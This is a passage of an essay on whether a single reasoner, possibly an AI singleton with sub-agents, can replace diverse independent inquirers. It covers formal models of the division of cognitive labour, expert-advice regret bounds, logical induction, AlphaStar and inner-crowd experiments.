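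However, the ruler may not know what the problem is like. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, compares this to hiring explorers for an unmapped region, when the right team depends on how rugged the land is. If the ruler is only choosing the height of an embankment, a slightly higher one will probably be about as good, and an engineer's experience of earlier embankments should help. We have less reason to expect either in a search for a completely different way of living with floods. Mayo-Wilson adds that in these models an extra member can never make a group worse, although real groups can have too many members to work well.

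### One searcher with everyone's steps

Hong and Page present their searchers as people, but each is only a short list of step sizes. Nothing in the model prevents one searcher from having a longer list.

If nine searchers have eleven step sizes between them, a single searcher given all eleven will stop only at a point where none of them leads any higher, and so will the group. The two might still finish at different points, because the order in which they try the steps affects where they stop. But if the single searcher keeps the nine original lists separate and works through them in the group's order, it will follow the same path as the group from every starting point and earn the same score.

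A single mind simulating a relay need not take longer than the group, since the members of a relay work one at a time anyway. In a tournament, nine people would finish sooner than one person doing nine searches in turn, but a machine might run all nine at once.

A single mind could also copy more complicated ways of sharing results. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) found in simulations that a group can do better when each member adopts a solution chosen at random from those better than its own than when everyone adopts the best one available. A single mind could use the same rule if it kept several unfinished solutions going.

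In the supplement, the best single searcher did far worse than any of the groups in almost every setting. But that searcher had only three step sizes, so the comparison was between three methods and many. A group is necessary because of this limit. The limit is reasonable for people, since few engineers have time to master every other trade, but a machine may be able to hold many more methods.

The theorem does not count against such a mind either, because it assumes that no single solver always finds the best solution. A mind with all the pool's methods always would, so the assumption excludes it. Thompson makes a related point about the simulation, that the ablest possible searcher would check all 2,000 points and no group could beat it. Checking every possible solution would not be feasible for a problem with too many of them.

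The model therefore supports using varied methods, but it gives no reason to spread them across separate people. It also assumes that the methods are already available. When Hong and Page raised the largest step from 12 to 20, the average score of ten random searchers rose from 94.53 to 96.08. A ruler whose sub-agents never step further than 12 would miss that gain and might not know that longer steps exist. A rival governor could introduce longer steps, but only if her training had not taught her to search in the same way. Mayo-Wilson thinks such similar training is probably common.

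The searchers also see the exact height of every point they check, and the group always moves to a higher point when one of them finds it. The model thus assumes that the group judges every idea correctly and acts on every improvement. Of the three jobs that other reasoners might do for the ruler, it covers only producing ideas. Unlike a ruler who rejects a better scheme out of pride, the group never refuses a higher point, so the model can't show whether rivals with power of their own would have made a difference.

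The searchers in Hong and Page's model also all agree on which points are higher. If two governors with different values took turns in a relay, each might see the other's improvement as a step down, and they could alternate between two schemes for ever. The model has no procedure for ending such a dispute, because it gives every searcher the same ranking.

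## Why does science gain from rival programmes, and could a planner assign them?

Hong and Page's searchers learn how good a solution is as soon as they check it. Scientists often spend years on an approach before they know whether it will succeed, so they must choose an approach on incomplete evidence. If they all judge that evidence correctly, they may all choose the same one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that this can be bad for science even when each scientist's choice is reasonable.

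Kitcher begins with the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. He imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49, and that every chemist switched to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrived. A "philosopher-monarch" who wanted the chemists to reach the truth eventually would have preferred to have some working on each theory, because the two were so evenly matched.

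In practice, stubborn minorities have sometimes kept working on theories that most of their colleagues had rejected. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston after nearly every other chemist had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit continued to develop the theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks both men helped their fields, though only du Toit turned out to be right.

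### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose the ruler of the flooded towns has ten researchers and wants to know why the old embankments keep collapsing. Method A looks for water seeping underneath them, and method B looks for animal burrows. Exactly one of the methods is right. The evidence gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and everyone accepts these figures. Each person using the right method has an independent, even chance of finding the fault, so n people using it will find it with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. If a people use method A and b people use method B, the group succeeds with probability

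0.6 · (1 − 0.5ᵃ) + 0.4 · (1 − 0.5ᵇ)

If all ten follow the better evidence and use method A, the group's chance of finding the fault is about 0.60. If they split five and five, it is about 0.97. The tenth person on method A adds only 0.0006 to that chance, because the other nine would almost certainly find the fault if seepage were the cause. The same person would add 0.2 by being the first to try method B.

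Kitcher solves the problem for any two methods whose returns have this shape. If N researchers are available, the methods are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and n people find a right method's answer with probability 1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ, then the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. In the embankment example k is about 0.69 and the formula gives 5.3, so five is the best whole number. Even a strong favourite rarely justifies putting everyone on one method. With ten researchers, the ruler should keep at least one on B unless A is more than 512 times as likely to be right.

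A researcher can believe in seepage and still go looking for burrows. Kitcher argues that this doesn't remove the puzzle, because people who only want true beliefs for themselves have no reason to spend years on a theory they think is probably false. They have a reason only when they care about what the whole group finds and notice what the others are already doing.

### How ambition divides the work

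Selfish motives can have the same effect. If whoever finds the fault wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, then each person's chance of winning if their method succeeds is smaller when more people use it. This gives scientists a reason to avoid crowded methods.

| On A | On B | Group finds the fault | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
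|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.799 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.898 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.966 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.116 | 0.078 |

When all ten use A, the first person to switch to B raises her chance of the prize from 0.06 to 0.20. Others follow until six are on A and four on B. Then a fifth person on B would have a chance of only 0.078 and a seventh person on A only 0.085, so nobody gains by moving. The group finds the fault with probability 0.966, almost as high as with the best split. Kitcher shows that when extra workers quickly raise a method's chance of success, the stable number of workers on the first method is close to p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which is six in this case.

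Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this priority rule as a device for spreading effort across research programmes in the way that benefits society most. The embankment example shows why the rule might work. If the ruler paid everyone who found the fault, however late, each researcher would have a 0.3 chance of payment on method A and 0.2 on method B, whatever the others did, so all ten would choose A.

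The priority rule suits cases in which a second discovery adds little to the first. Once somebody has shown the ruler the burrows, paying someone else to find them achieves little. But Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer on sight, whereas many scientific results need checking. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) therefore objects that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's studies.

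Ambition also works badly when a method achieves little until enough people take it up. Imagine a hundred researchers and two methods, A and B, that each progress slowly at first and need thirty people to reach their full promise. If everyone is on A, each person has a 0.006 chance of the prize. One person who switched to B alone would have a chance of about 0.001, so nobody moves. The group's chance of success stays at 0.6, although a split of sixty and forty would be certain to succeed. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team to B. Fifteen people who moved together would each have a chance of about 0.013, and others would then have reason to join them. In this case, a little of what Kitcher calls "local autocracy" makes the community more flexible.

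The researchers in Kitcher's model know which methods exist, how promising each one is and how many people are using it. He defends this assumption as a tidier version of judgements that scientists really make, such as the feeling that too many people are working on something. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who criticised both Kitcher's model and Strevens's, assume that scientists know much less at the start. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an "epistemic landscape" in which each point is a research approach with some payoff. The scientists learn the landscape's shape only by exploring it.

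### When everyone hears everything

A group that starts with people working on both methods can still abandon one method through bad luck. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so two of them test the new one.

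Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests count slightly against it. Each result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two misleading results is 0.16. When all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most confident researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

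Zollman then simulated larger groups. The old treatment worked half the time and the new one worked with probability 0.501, though the researchers thought it might be 0.499. In each round, every researcher gave their preferred treatment to 1,000 patients, then used their own results and those of the colleagues they were linked to in revising how likely they thought it was that the new treatment was better. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher heard from only two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. With ten researchers, the circle succeeded about 97% of the time and the fully connected group about 89%.

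But the fully connected groups were much faster. When Zollman tested every network of three to six researchers, he found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Well-connected groups changed their minds more abruptly. If only one person was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely to drop it in the next round as the most reliable network of that size.

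Something similar may have happened in research on stomach ulcers. In the nineteenth century some doctors suspected bacteria and others suspected excess acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in the stomach in tissue from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the bacterial theory. But the stain he used does not show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers. If Palmer's study had reached fewer researchers, more of them might have kept looking for bacteria.

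Such a group needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both options properly and then ends. One way to get it is to limit communication. Zollman later showed that another is to give researchers more extreme starting beliefs, which take more evidence to shift. The two methods work badly together, because stubborn researchers who hear little from each other can still be divided after 10,000 rounds.

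The benefit of hearing from fewer colleagues depends heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of values for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above. Zollman's rate of 0.501 gives an average of one extra cure per 1,000 patients, while chance alone commonly shifts the total by about sixteen. At 0.525 the average is 25 extra cures, which chance rarely obscures for long.

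Large groups are also hard to mislead, because they pool so many results. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, Rosenstock and colleagues found that full communication led to the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The circle led to it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds.

Limiting communication therefore helps mainly when a small group has little data and the options are nearly equal. Evidence from outside these simulations is more favourable to limits. Angere and Olsson (2016) cite studies in fields such as social psychology and economics that found dense communication harmed groups in a wide range of cases. In a more recent review, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

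The case for transient diversity is stronger than the case for secrecy. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, transient diversity helps in all the models they discuss, and there are better ways to get it than withholding results. Some researchers can keep testing both options even when one looks worse, or researchers in a field can require more data before they drop a theory. Either way, everyone still sees all the results.

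### Good habits for one, bad habits for many

A researcher who keeps testing a favourite theory despite the evidence against it may do poorly alone and still be useful to a group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, prove several theorems about such cases. Their thesis is that a rule of inquiry can be good for a person working alone and bad for a group, or the reverse. They count a rule as good if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 1 as inquiry continues indefinitely.

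Suppose a researcher usually picks the treatment that has done best so far but occasionally picks one at random. When she works alone, she picks at random with probability 1/n in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops experimenting for good and eventually finds the best treatment. But suppose she experiments less when she has other people's evidence, so that with one colleague the probability drops to 1/n². Those probabilities add up to about 1.64, so on average she will make fewer than two random choices in her career. If her colleague follows the same rule, both may settle permanently on a worse treatment.

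In the reverse case, each researcher has a favourite treatment, tries it with probability 1/n, and otherwise picks the treatment that has done best so far. A researcher working alone might never try the best treatment. But a group that includes a supporter of every treatment will find the best one, because its supporter keeps testing it and the good results gradually spread to everyone else.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also found a limit to the thesis. If each member's rule would succeed in any network, whatever the other members did, then the group will succeed too. Their theorems cover only whether rules succeed in the very long run, so they don't show how long a group of enthusiasts would take.

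It is also unclear how often real groups do well because their members reason badly. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about claimed examples. One of the best known is the information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices instead of relying on their own information. Rich and Liu reinterpret it as a form of cooperation.

The thesis implies that the ruler shouldn't give every sub-agent the ruler's own habits, however good they are. But it doesn't require the favourite treatments to belong to different people. One mind could give each sub-agent a different favourite and pool their results. That mind would then be a single inquirer that keeps testing every treatment, which is a sound rule for someone working alone.

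### The planner as the benchmark

All this can be read as favouring the single mind. Kitcher's monarch sets the standard for ambitious researchers, who can't do better because the monarch's split is by definition the best available. In the embankment example they come close, reaching 0.966 to the monarch's 0.969. A monarch with ten sub-agents could order five of them to look for burrows without offering a prize. If a method needed thirty workers to get going, one with enough sub-agents could send thirty at once.

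The ruler could handle Zollman's problem too. Zollman's researchers abandon the better treatment because each uses whichever one looks best at the time. A ruler that directs all the trials can let everyone see every result and still order two sub-agents to keep testing the new treatment. It could also stop its sub-agents from hearing each other's results, which is hard to do with people who publish papers and talk at conferences, but it would have little need to. It is less certain that one mind would keep exploring an option it had come to doubt.

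Kitcher also gives the monarch "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories and complete control over the researchers. Real rulers misjudge the odds, but in the embankment example this does surprisingly little harm. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.6 for method A and 0.4 for method B. A ruler who wrongly gave A a probability of 0.95 would still put only seven people on it and three on B, and the group's chance of success would be 0.945. A ruler who gave A a probability of 0.99 would still keep two people on B, and the chance would be about 0.90.

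Prize-seekers who made the same mistake would do much worse. If they all gave A a probability of 0.95, each would expect a 0.095 chance of the prize from staying on A with the other nine, and only 0.025 from moving to B alone. All ten would stay, and the group's chance of success would be 0.60. Competition protects a group from a misjudgement of the odds only if some of the competitors don't share it. If two of the ten thought the methods equally promising, they would move to B and raise the group's chance back to 0.90. As with the jury theorem, the group benefits when its members don't all make the same error, and the ruler might get this benefit by asking sub-agents who estimate the odds differently.

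A missing option is more serious than a wrong probability. If nobody at court has thought of burrows, even the best possible planner will assign all ten people to seepage and fail 40% of the time.

### What the centre does not know

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that planners were usually in this position. In an article published by the Polanyi Society, Beddelem traces Polanyi's involvement in the argument to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that comprehensive planning of science was compatible with a limited academic freedom.

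In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares the scientific community to a market and treats the free cooperation of independent scientists as a simplified model of a free society. He imagines many helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They will finish soonest if they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can see what to try next. A director who told every helper what to do would limit the team to what the director could work out alone. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* similarly describes coordination among scientists as "neither planned nor explicit".

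Polanyi's helpers can all see the whole puzzle, so his argument for independence doesn't support limiting communication. He wants people to know what the others have found and to decide for themselves what to do about it.

Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about economies, but it applies to any planner. No single mind has all the information relevant to how a society should use its resources. If one did, Hayek says, the problem of finding their best use would be "purely one of logic". People know about particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo, and much of this knowledge would lose its detail or go out of date before it reached a central office. Prices let people adjust to what others know without anyone collecting it all.

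On this view, Kitcher assumes the monarch already knows the hardest things to find out, which are the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the rate at which extra workers help. The people best placed to judge these are often those already doing the work. A researcher who has spent a year digging under embankments may sense that the seepage theory is unlikely to succeed but be unable to explain why in a report.

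This objection is serious for a ruler who directs ten human researchers or tries to manage the provinces of five rival governors, but weaker for a mind that directs its own sub-agents. People can't hand over everything they know, but a machine might be able to inspect a sub-agent's complete records, and perhaps its reasoning. That would still take time and attention, so a mind with a million sub-agents could fall as far behind as a government ministry.

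Such a mind could delegate instead. It could give each sub-agent a budget and let it choose its own method, or offer Kitcher's prize internally and let the sub-agents distribute themselves among the programmes. Local knowledge would then guide the work, although the mind could still take back any budget or discretion it had granted. Polanyi and Hayek give good reasons for leaving decisions to those who have the relevant knowledge, but they would need a further argument to show that those who decide must also be beyond central control.

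Delegating to sub-agents does not help with knowledge that, like the governor's gauge readings, never reached the ruler. If a farmer has noticed badgers near the river, the ruler will not ask her about them, because it hasn't thought of burrows. Her observation will probably matter only if she can investigate it herself or someone nearby is free to act on it. The ruler could allow for this by leaving local people the money and discretion to pursue questions it has never heard of, and letting them keep both even when the questions look foolish.

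An internal prize also works only if the ruler keeps its word. If the ruler has already ordered stone for deeper foundations, it can cancel the search for burrows before anyone finds them, and a sub-agent that expects this will choose method A from the start. Independent researchers are better protected from this, but others may ignore their work. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He carried on after failing to convince the authorities, who eventually fined him. But he could not publish his results, and without what Longino calls uptake, his success did not change the field, and most researchers went on studying acid for another twenty years.

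## Can one reasoner hold many rival hypotheses and lose nothing?

Suppose a single reasoner has already heard every rival view and only has to decide whom to believe. A branch of mathematics called prediction with expert advice studies this problem. It offers the strongest formal case for the single mind, because it shows that one forecaster can do almost as well as the best of many rivals without knowing in advance which is best.

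### Keeping score of a thousand experts

Every day, a thousand experts predict whether the river will pass a certain mark the next day. The ruler hears all their predictions, makes its own, and then sees whether the river passes the mark. An expert can be a person, a sub-agent or a rule as crude as "the same as today".

If one of the thousand experts is never wrong, the ruler can follow the majority and drop everyone who errs. Whenever the ruler makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining experts have made it too, so the ruler can make at most nine mistakes before only the perfect expert is left.

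Usually no expert is perfect, so this rule would eventually drop everyone. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) describes a safer rule, in which an error only reduces an expert's weight. Suppose each error halves that weight, and the ruler gives the answer with more total weight behind it. When the ruler is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls by at least a quarter. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best expert. If that expert has made ten mistakes, the ruler has made at most 48.

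The ruler can do better by cutting weights more gently and choosing its answer partly by chance. If experts with 70% of the weight predict a rise, the ruler predicts a rise with probability 0.7. Chance helps because an opponent who knew a fixed rule could make it fail. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that when experts can give more than yes-or-no answers, such an opponent can make any rule that doesn't use chance fail in every round, even though some expert rarely fails.

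The ruler's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best expert. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, count the ruler's mistakes as an average over its random choices. With N experts and T rounds, the ruler can keep its regret to at most

√((T/2) · ln N)

by multiplying an expert's weight by e^(−η) after each error, where η = √(8 ln N / T). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, each error cuts an expert's weight by about 7%, and the bound is about 186 extra errors, or under 2% a round. A ruler whose best expert errs 1,000 times should expect to err at most 1,186 times.

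The jury theorem requires competence and independence, but this result holds even if nearly all the experts are incompetent and copy each other, and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Adding experts also reduces accuracy only slightly, since a million of them would raise the bound only from 186 to 263.

No method can improve on this bound in general, and Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) helps explain why. Suppose that in each round, separate fair coin tosses decide what the river does and what each expert predicts. The ruler will be wrong about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, and so will a typical expert, but the luckiest of the thousand will do better by roughly the amount of the bound. The ruler could not have known which expert would be lucky, so it could not have avoided much of its "regret".

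The guarantee is weaker when there are few rounds. With a thousand experts and thirty great floods to predict, the bound is about ten extra errors, a third of all the predictions.

### Rivals inside one reasoner

A Bayesian mixture applies the same idea to probabilities. The reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight and forecasts with the weighted average. After each outcome, it leaves the hypotheses unchanged but multiplies each weight by the probability of that outcome under its hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the chance of a flood each year is 0.2 under one and 0.6 under the other. The mixture's forecast is 0.4. If a flood comes, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the forecast for the following year rises to 0.5.

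A market of separate people can produce the same numbers. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study bettors who each stake the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. They prove that wealth in such a market always shifts among bettors as Bayes' law shifts weight among hypotheses. For example, if two bettors start with half the money each, and one believes each of the two hypotheses above, the market price of a flood is 0.4. After a flood, they hold 25% and 75% of the money. They score forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a thousand bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss never exceeds the best bettor's by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many rounds there are.

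A single mind can therefore use arithmetic to shift influence towards whoever has forecast well, as this market does with money. But the model takes the bettors' forecasts as given, so it leaves out the trader who rides upstream to look at the river because she hopes to profit from what she sees.

Logical induction uses rival programs to correct a single reasoner's probabilities. It concerns facts that the reasoner could work out but hasn't yet, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner built as a market, in which a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. The traders are programs inside the reasoner, each with a limited budget. Every day the algorithm combines a growing number of them into one trading firm and finds prices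 at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. As a result, no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A trader can correct the prices without knowing which statements are true. For example, if a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 45, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and be sure of a dollar, so the prices have to change.

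This comes close to building Longino's uptake into a single mind. The traders have no resources outside the reasoner, yet the reasoner can't ignore a trader that keeps finding the same fault. The design is theoretical, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical because it runs extremely slowly and has no way to choose which questions to think about.

Engineers can also design rivalry that works in practice. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a later program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II in a league of competing players. A program that only plays against itself can cycle through the same strategies, as if it learned to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. The league therefore included main players, which tried to beat everyone, and "exploiters", trained to expose the main players' weaknesses. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active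 human players. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the league with exploiters better at finding weaknesses.

Some of AlphaStar's variety came from human play. According to DeepMind, even a diverse league would have had "almost no chance" of finding good strategies without some prior knowledge. The agents began by imitating humans, which already made them better than 84% of active players, and the training kept steering them back towards human strategies.

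### What the guarantees leave out

The regret bound compares the ruler only with the best expert in the pool. If that expert is wrong 4,000 times out of 10,000, the ruler can be wrong 4,186 times without violating the bound. If nobody at court has thought of burrows, the ruler can weigh the experts perfectly and still keep repairing the wrong part of the embankment.

One response is to make the pool of hypotheses enormous. Solomonoff's theory of induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues took as a model, weighs every hypothesis that a computer program could express and favours the simpler ones. No computer can run this in full. Logical induction can run on a computer, but it finds its traders by listing every fast enough program in turn. The ruler still has to write down and run each extra hypothesis, even though the logarithm means that each one barely raises the bound.

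The ruler must also learn who was right. In the river example, it can score all thousand experts each day, including those it ignored. This is seldom possible with policies, because a ruler that builds the embankment won't see what would have happened had the towns moved. Seldin compares an investor, who can look up the price of every share, with a doctor, who sees only the effect of the treatment the patient received.

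A reasoner who sees only the result of the option they tried can make many more errors. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a bound of 2√(K · ln K · T) on the extra errors, where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 960, compared with 107 if the reasoner could see every option's result. With a thousand options it is about 16,600, which is more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Learning is easier when many experts are choosing among a few options, because trying one option tests every expert who recommended it.

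Sometimes a reasoner gets no useful feedback. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) classifies simple repeated decisions as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, according to how fast regret must grow. In hopeless ones, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method the reasoner uses. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a hopeless case in which two actions produce the same feedback. A ruler faces such a case if he chooses every year between two ways of compensating displaced families and never hears from them again. Many moral questions may also provide no useful feedback.

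*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction gives probabilities even to statements that no proof will ever settle, and makes them obey basic rules. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. These rules keep the reasoner's opinions consistent but don't guarantee that they are correct.

The remaining difficulty is that a single evaluator, here the ruler, sets all the weights. The ruler can judge the experts' river forecasts by comparing them with what happened, but judging their policy recommendations also requires deciding how many ruined houses are as bad as one death. If the ruler's scoring leaves out the distress of families who lose their homes, the experts who worry about it will keep scoring worse and lose influence. More data won't correct this, because the ruler will score it the same way.

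Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, seem at first to solve the problem. They let each expert judge the forecaster by that expert's own scoring rule, and prove that one forecaster can do nearly as well as every expert under that expert's rule. If the forecaster must do this for a thousand experts under a second scoring rule as well as under log loss, the bound on its extra log loss rises only from 6.9 to 7.6.

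However, the proof requires scoring rules under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the true probability. Evaluators can then disagree about how bad a given error is, but they all agree on what the perfect forecast would be. If two governors rank lives and homes differently, the best policy for one may be a poor policy for the other. The theorem's result that one mind can serve many evaluators therefore doesn't extend to evaluators who want different things.

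### Would a singleton explore enough?

Even when all these conditions hold, the ruler has only weighed the hypotheses it was given. In July 2026 Millidge asked whether a singleton could also do all the exploring it needs by itself, and leaned towards yes but called the question open.

Millidge assumes that better communication and AI alignment will largely remove the trouble that large organisations have in getting their parts to cooperate, and so sets that problem aside. That leaves two kinds of benefit from having many agents. Information benefits come from agents who know their own circumstances, as Hayek argued. Exploration benefits come from agents who try different things, including things that usually fail.

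Millidge expects faster communication to leave less and less knowledge stuck in one place, and notes that large internet companies already centrally plan big areas of economic activity. This is plausible for knowledge that somebody has recorded. Faster communication would bring the gauge readings to court instantly, but it wouldn't make anyone ask about badgers. Millidge similarly concedes that what a mind chooses to measure depends on the picture of the world it already has.

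Whether a singleton could explore as well as many separate reasoners is harder to judge, because today's evidence mostly suggests it could not. Big companies rarely develop new businesses as well as the wider economy does, and successful scientists tend to narrow their interests. Millidge thinks a singleton could avoid the causes of both problems. Companies hold back partly because a new product may take sales from an old one, and because they won't give founders the large ownership stakes that would motivate them. Sub-agents that shared the singleton's goals would not need such stakes. A singleton could also avoid the limits of a scientist's single lifetime and fairly fixed temperament by following many paths at once and reshaping its own parts.

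Millidge argues that a singleton could easily imitate the random variation of evolution, because mutations follow simple statistical patterns. Inventors and entrepreneurs are harder to imitate, because someone who works on one odd idea for years gets much further from accepted opinion than random changes would take her. To match this, a singleton would have to let its sub-agents drift far apart and then bring them back together without breaking up.

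It would also have to pursue paths it thinks are bad, since many good ideas look bad at first. Algorithms that learn only from what they try already do this in a small way. One method in *Learning in repeated auctions* picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds, about 5% with ten options and 10,000 rounds. But a new flood scheme may need years of work before it shows any result, so an occasional random trial would teach the ruler little. The ruler would have to keep paying for the scheme while believing it will fail.

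Alignment doesn't obviously help with this, although Millidge relies on it to explain why a singleton would do better than a company. Alignment may remove the conflict between a founder and her employer, but a founder's stubbornness is useful when her employer is wrong. A sub-agent that fully shares the ruler's aims and trusts its judgement may drop a good scheme as soon as the ruler disapproves.

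Millidge also argues that a singleton could search more efficiently, because it would not repeat other people's work or forget which paths had failed. That is an advantage, but repeating work isn't always wasteful. Palmer's failure to find bacteria in the stomach was well recorded, and the field would have gained if more people had ignored it. Millidge recognises that a singleton could become unable to move past its own earlier conclusions.

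The deepest problem the essay raises is how a singleton evaluates ideas. It can't pursue every path, so it needs an evaluator to decide which to cut. If the evaluator wrongly rates a whole class of ideas as poor, it will cut them wherever they appear, and the singleton may seem to explore widely while its sub-agents all follow paths of the same approved kind. Millidge proposes using several evaluators, to reflect the singleton's uncertainty about how to judge, and searching for new standards of judgement as well as new ideas. Some pure randomness would be a last, inefficient safeguard.

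Suppose an evaluator rejects half of all good ideas. If five such evaluators make independent errors and any one of them can fund an idea, all five will reject the same good idea only about 3% of the time. If funding requires a majority of the five, the group will still reject half of all good ideas. Adding evaluators therefore protects unusual ideas only if each can fund an idea without the others' agreement, but this also means more bad ideas get funded.

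Now suppose that 30% of good ideas fall into a blind spot that all five evaluators inherited from the ruler, and that each evaluator still rejects half of the good ideas overall. The group will miss about 30% of good ideas, even if the ruler adds more evaluators with the same blind spot. The ruler could look for evaluators unlike itself, but it would have to recognise which differences are useful.

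Millidge's broader reasons for optimism don't settle this. One is that designed systems have often come to outperform natural ones. Another is that mathematicians already know what perfect exploration would be in principle, although Millidge adds that it would take far too much computation and is perfect only relative to the hypotheses and standards one starts with. Millidge also cites AlphaStar as a strong example of centrally organised exploration. AlphaStar is a strong example, but every StarCraft game ends with a known result, nobody disputes what winning means, and human players supplied many of the initial ideas.

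The case for yes is therefore good where the ruler can state the goal and test the results, and weaker where it might be wrong about what counts as a good result. Millidge wonders whether a singleton with truly independent evaluators would start to resemble a decentralised system again. That depends largely on who controls their budgets, because if the ruler can withdraw the money whenever it thinks an evaluator is mistaken, its own judgement again decides which ideas survive.

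## How well do people do when they argue with themselves?

Nobody can yet observe a singleton consulting its sub-agents, but psychologists have often studied people doing something similar. A person can guess a number twice, look for reasons why her first guess was wrong, or ask a colleague to argue against her plan. Experimenters can compare the result with what another person would have added. A human mind is a poor substitute for a machine that could run five complete reasoners, so some human limits may not apply to the machine.

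### Guessing twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked the same questions again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Steegen et al. (2014) repeated the experiment, but later researchers disagree about whether they found the same benefit of delay.

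The Dutch casino chain Holland Casino unintentionally ran a much larger test. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, it invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, and offered €100,000 for the closest guess. People could enter more than once, and about 60,000 did so each year. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses.

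Some guesses were so high that the mean guess in 2013 was 74,936, although the container held 12,564 objects. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore took logarithms of the guesses, so that guessing double the true number counted as the same size of error as guessing half of it. On that scale, the mean squared error in 2013 was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two.

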